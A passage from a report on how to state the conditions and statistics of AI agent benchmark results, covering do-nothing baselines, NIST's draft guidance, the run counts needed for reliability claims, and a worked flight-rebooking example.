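- give statistical significance, guidance on interpretation, and baselines for comparison.

In 38% of τ-bench's original airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a ticket that doesn't allow it, and the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing therefore passes all of these tasks. Zhu and colleagues point out that its 38% score beats the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o. A reader who sees a score of 54% on such a test should also know the 38% baseline for doing nothing.

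None of the 13 items directly covers determinism, feedback or observation. The checklist deals with two of them elsewhere, in its rules for building a benchmark. The environment should be frozen at release and reset between tasks, and the agent should have no access to the answers. A benchmark could follow these rules and still leave readers to work out from the code what the agent could see or how often it could retry.

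Microsoft recommends attaching an "environment manifest" to every result. It lists the operating system, the tool versions, the model version, the harness version and the configuration of the language server. The list is short enough that people might fill it in, and software could collect most of it. The manifest is meant to explain why two machines gave different scores. It covers one kind of feedback, the language server's warnings, but has no place for retries, hidden information or random tool failures, so two evaluations with identical manifests could differ in all three.

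NIST's guidance is the closest to an official standard. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft is voluntary and covers agents as well as language models. It came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

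The draft covers more of the conditions than the other two lists. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) says it covers the agent's harness, its budgets of tokens, time and money, and the rules for when an open-ended task stops. DCOD's *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026) gives an example of such a budget, 500,000 weighted tokens for an agent's input and output, and says that evaluators should also record settings such as temperature and reasoning effort. Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (2026) reports that the draft treats internet access as a particularly consequential choice, because an agent may find the answers online. The draft also advises evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark tested.

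The Princeton University comment quotes the draft's warning that "task environmental conditions" may cause random or systematic variation that the statistical analysis misses. The Princeton researchers propose that evaluators follow the method of Rabanser and colleagues, with several runs of every task and varied wording, formats and faults, and report how much the results change. They also object that the draft treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They consider repeated runs essential because a single run cannot measure consistency.

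| Guidance | Determinism | Feedback | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist | A frozen, reproducible environment, as a design rule | No reporting item | No access to the answers, as a design rule |
| Microsoft's manifest | Only indirectly, through software versions | Language server configuration | No field |
| NIST's draft, as others describe it | A warning that environmental conditions can cause variation | Budgets and stopping rules | Internet access |

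International guidance has mostly not covered agent evaluations so far. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. It excludes agent evaluations because they raise further questions about reliability, harness design and the configuration of the test environment. For those questions, it refers readers to NIST's draft and Zhu and colleagues' checklist, among others.

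### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose an agent succeeds in ten runs out of ten. The observed rate is 100%, but an agent with a true success rate of 74% would also produce ten straight successes about 5% of the time, since 0.74^10 is about 0.05. Ten successes therefore support only the claim that the rate is at least 74%, at 95% confidence. In general, n successes in n independent runs support a rate of at least

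0.05^(1/n)

To claim a rate R, an evaluator needs enough failure-free runs for R^n to fall to 0.05 or below, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln R. If one run fails, the number goes up by more than half:

| Claimed success rate | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

The evaluator has to choose the number of runs and allowed failures in advance. Someone who keeps testing until they get a long enough streak will eventually get one, even from a mediocre agent. The runs must also be independent. If a reservation system works better on some days than others, 299 runs on one good afternoon mostly show that the agent works on good days, so it is better to spread the runs across different days.

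A test like this is hard to pass. An agent with a true success rate of exactly 99% has only a 5% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure, and one with a true rate of 99.9% has a 74% chance. An agent that fails the test may therefore still have a true rate of 99% or higher.

When every run succeeds, the usual estimate of the standard error is zero, which misleadingly suggests perfect precision. Milletarì and Kundu warn that a zero estimate does not establish a true success rate of 100%.

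### More tasks or more runs

The calculations above apply to one task, or to runs that each use a new task drawn at random. Most evaluations instead run a fixed list of tasks several times each. Milletarì and Kundu show how to calculate the uncertainty in that case. With M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the average success rate is

v / M + q / (M × N)

where v is the variance of the true success probability between tasks, and q is the average of p(1 − p), with p the success probability of a task. The first term comes from having tested only some of the tasks that the agent might meet. The second comes from luck in individual runs. Running the same tasks more often shrinks only the second term.

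In a simulated evaluation, 20 tasks are each run 20 times, with an average success rate of 48%. Treating the 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Accounting for variation between tasks gives 7.3 points, almost three times as much. The 95% interval for the wider population of similar tasks is therefore about 34% to 63%, not 43% to 53%. For a claim about only these 20 tasks, the variation between tasks drops out of the calculation and the standard error is about 2 points. Evaluators therefore have to state in the report whether the interval covers only the tasks tested or similar tasks too.

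Spreading the same 400 runs over more tasks would have given a more precise average. In the simulation, success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes v equal to 1/12 and q equal to 1/6. With these values, the formula gives a standard error of about 6.8 points for 20 runs of each of 20 tasks, and 2.5 points for one run of each of 400 tasks. But with one run per task, nobody can calculate pass^k or tell an inconsistent agent from one that always fails the same tasks. A sensible compromise is to use as many tasks as possible while running each at least five times or so. Neither more tasks nor more runs will help if the tasks are unlike those the agent is given in actual use.

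Task-level results are worth publishing too, because an average can hide losses. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on business tasks. On 104 banking-support tasks, its average success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. The observed rate rose on 69 tasks and fell on 28. Some of those falls were probably due to chance, since only 46 of the 97 changes were statistically significant. Still, a bank whose customers mostly make requests like those in the 28 tasks should not assume that the trained model will serve it better.

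Similar statistical guidance from NIST (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses a regression model that splits the variance in scores into its sources and estimates how hard each question is. NIST illustrates the method with 22 language models on three question-and-answer benchmarks. For agents, an evaluator could add variables for conditions such as the fault rate to this kind of model.

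### The flight-rebooking claim, rewritten

A company might describe its agent in one line: "Our agent rebooks flights with 90% reliability." With invented results, a full statement could read:

> The evaluator ran the agent (September model release, harness 3.2, full history kept) ten times on each of 40 rebooking tasks. The agent succeeded in 360 of 400 runs, or 90% (95% interval for similar tasks: 85% to 95%). It succeeded every time on 30 tasks, and in 60 of the 100 runs on the other ten, which all involved partly used tickets. The evaluator left out no runs. Every run started from the same copy of the reservation database, which only the agent could change. The evaluator replayed five logged runs 60 times each, and every replay matched. The agent saw the output or error message of each call, could change its plan, and could repeat a failed call once. It could not restart a task or see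 the grader's verdict. It could look up every relevant seat and fare rule, but could not restore a cancelled ticket. No run reached the limit of 15 minutes or 30 calls. On the live system, other customers buy seats, payment calls sometimes time out, and some fare rules are not in any record the agent can open. The evaluator has not tested these conditions and expects a lower success rate under them.

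The one-line version also omits how the 90% was calculated. The same 400 runs give a pass@5 of 100%, because any five runs of any task include at least one success, and a pass^5 of about 76%. A company could report either of these figures or the 90% as "reliability".

| Conclusion a reader might draw | From the one-line claim | From the full statement |
|---|---|---|
| The agent usually succeeds on a frozen copy of the system | No, because the claim doesn't mention one | Yes |
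| The agent is less consistent with partly used tickets | No | Yes, on these tasks |
| The agent will succeed in 90% of live rebookings | No | No |
| The live success rate will probably be below 90% | No | Yes, but not by how much |
| A rival that scored 93% is better | No | Only if it faced the same tasks and conditions, and the gap is larger than chance would explain |

The evaluator cannot claim a 99% success rate on ordinary tickets from the 30 tasks without partly used tickets. The agent succeeded in all 300 runs on those tasks, and 299 are enough for the claim according to the earlier table, but the evaluator picked out the tasks after seeing that the agent had never failed on them, so the selection excluded any failures. To make the claim, the evaluator would have to define "ordinary tickets" first and then run 299 new tests, each on a newly drawn ticket.

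Neither version is enough to forecast results on the live system, but the full one suggests precautions the airline could take. It could route requests involving partly used tickets to its staff, ask for a test with payment timeouts, and have an employee confirm each change before it takes effect. The Princeton University comment similarly recommends that reports distinguish between agents that assist a person and agents that work alone, since a 90% success rate may be good enough for the first kind but far too low for the second.

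A product page has no room for the full statement, but the marked fields fit into a few sentences: "On a frozen copy of the reservation system, the agent (September model, harness 3.2) rebooked flights correctly in 90% of 400 runs (40 tasks, ten runs each). It saw the result of each call and could look up every relevant fare and seat, revise its plan, and repeat a failed call once, but it could not restart. The test had no competing customers, payment timeouts or hidden fare rules."

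Evaluators may be most reluctant to fill in the last field, on differences from use, because it weakens their own result. The UK AI Security Institute described such differences in its April 2026 report on tests in cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that an agent tries to take over. The institute wrote that its ranges are easier targets than many real networks because they have no active defenders or defensive tools, and the agent faces no penalty for actions that would set off a security alert. It therefore did not claim that the model it tested could break into a well-defended network. It did not estimate how much defenders would lower the success rate, but readers know that the rate would be lower and why.

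### Five benchmarks in the same terms

The same fields can describe a benchmark before anyone has run an agent on it. The table classifies five current benchmarks from their developers' descriptions. "Confirm by replay" means a reader should not call the environment deterministic or stochastic until someone has run a replay test. The last column gives a setting that evaluators need to report with each published score, because the benchmark does not fix it.

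| Benchmark | Determinism | Feedback | Observation | What a score must add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, telecom | Stochastic, because a language model plays the user | Tool results and the user's replies | Company records through tools, the phone only through the user | Whether the user or the agent operated the phone |
| OccuBench | Tool responses can vary, because a language model writes them | Tool responses, including error messages for visible faults | Only what the tools return, which silent faults can make outdated or incomplete | Which faults were switched on |
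| AsgardBench | Confirm by replay | In the standard version, whether each action worked but not why | Images of the scene | How detailed the failure messages were |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Confirm by replay, task by task | The output of each command | Whatever the agent reads through the command line | The harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Confirm by replay | The state of the game after each action | Everything needed to solve the game, according to ARC Prize, but the agent must infer the rules | The harness and the reasoning effort |

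All five are closed-loop. They differ in details such as who holds the missing information and whether the agent learns why an action failed.

### Fixed and varied conditions

An environment that changes by itself can make scores incomparable without anyone noticing. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld had stopped working because websites had changed since the benchmark's release. Many of the graders checked for page elements that the redesigned sites no longer had. The broken tasks lowered the score of one agent, UI-TARS, by 28 percentage points. An agent tested before the redesigns would have scored much higher than an equally good one tested afterwards.

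But fixing the conditions can also remove events that matter in use. The checklist recommends that evaluators detect when a tool's online service is interrupted and stop the evaluation. That is reasonable for comparing two agents, since an outage might affect only one of them. It also means the score doesn't measure how an agent handles outages, which the airline's customers will certainly encounter.

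The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators always grade outputs in the same way, but choose how strictly to standardise how models produce them based on the purpose of the test. For agents, this means using the same grader everywhere and choosing the environment to suit the decision. For example, an airline choosing between two agents needs to test both under the same conditions, while an airline deciding whether to put one agent into service needs to test it under conditions like its own.

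An evaluator can largely reconcile these aims by giving every agent the same set of varied conditions. For example, the evaluator can generate 50 patterns of timeouts and lost seats from 50 seeds and test each agent on all 50. Some variation is worthwhile even for a comparison, because unreliable tools can change the ranking, as they did in *AgentNoiseBench*.

When the number of runs is limited, it is often best to test a fixed baseline and the one or two variations that matter most in use, all on the same tasks. Suppose the airline runs its agent 200 times on the frozen database and 200 times with payment timeouts, and the agent succeeds in 90% and 80% of runs respectively. The success rate drops by 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points if the runs are independent. That is enough to show that timeouts do harm, but a test of this size would not reliably detect a drop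 of 5 points.

ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft NIST method for building assessments around an organisation's own aims instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. Tailored tests would represent actual use better, but other organisations could not compare their own scores with the results. A conditions statement is more important for these tests because readers cannot infer the conditions from the name of a well-known benchmark.

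### Cost, length and unknown conditions of use

Stating an evaluation's conditions requires no extra runs, because the evaluator has already chosen the harness, the limits and the number of retries. Repeated runs do cost money, but the amounts are modest for short tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's airline entry on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $3.60 a run, so 299 runs would cost roughly $1,080, a small amount for an airline that plans to let the agent handle thousands of bookings.

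The objection is much stronger for tasks that take hours. An evaluator who can run an eight-hour task only ten times cannot support a claim of 99%, but can make a weaker one. "Ten successes in ten runs, which supports a rate of at least 74%" is as easy to write as "100%", and a buyer can see from it how much remains unknown.

Length is a smaller problem. The full rebooking statement takes less than a page, and the short version takes three sentences. Much of the rest could be machine-readable, so that people see it only when they need it. Schrock (2026), an individual draft submitted to the internet standards process, proposes a signed record that ties an agent's test results to the versions of the harness and the test suite. Leaving out a failed test would invalidate the record. The signature would show that nobody had altered the results, but not that the test resembled real use.

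Evaluators often don't know the conditions in which an agent will be used, but they can still describe the conditions of their own tests. A company that sells a general-purpose agent can't foresee whether a customer will connect it to an airline, a hospital or a warehouse. Each customer can compare the test conditions with its own. If the company reports that "no tool call failed at random", an airline whose payment system times out can tell that the test didn't include such failures.

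Customers may not know their own conditions well either. The airline may have no record of how often payment calls time out, or of how many fare rules are missing from its database. In that case, it can have the agent propose changes for a few weeks while an employee carries them out, and log what goes wrong. This would not test the payment calls, since the employee makes them, but it would show how often they time out and which records the agent could not find. The evaluator could then build those faults into the next test at the same rates.
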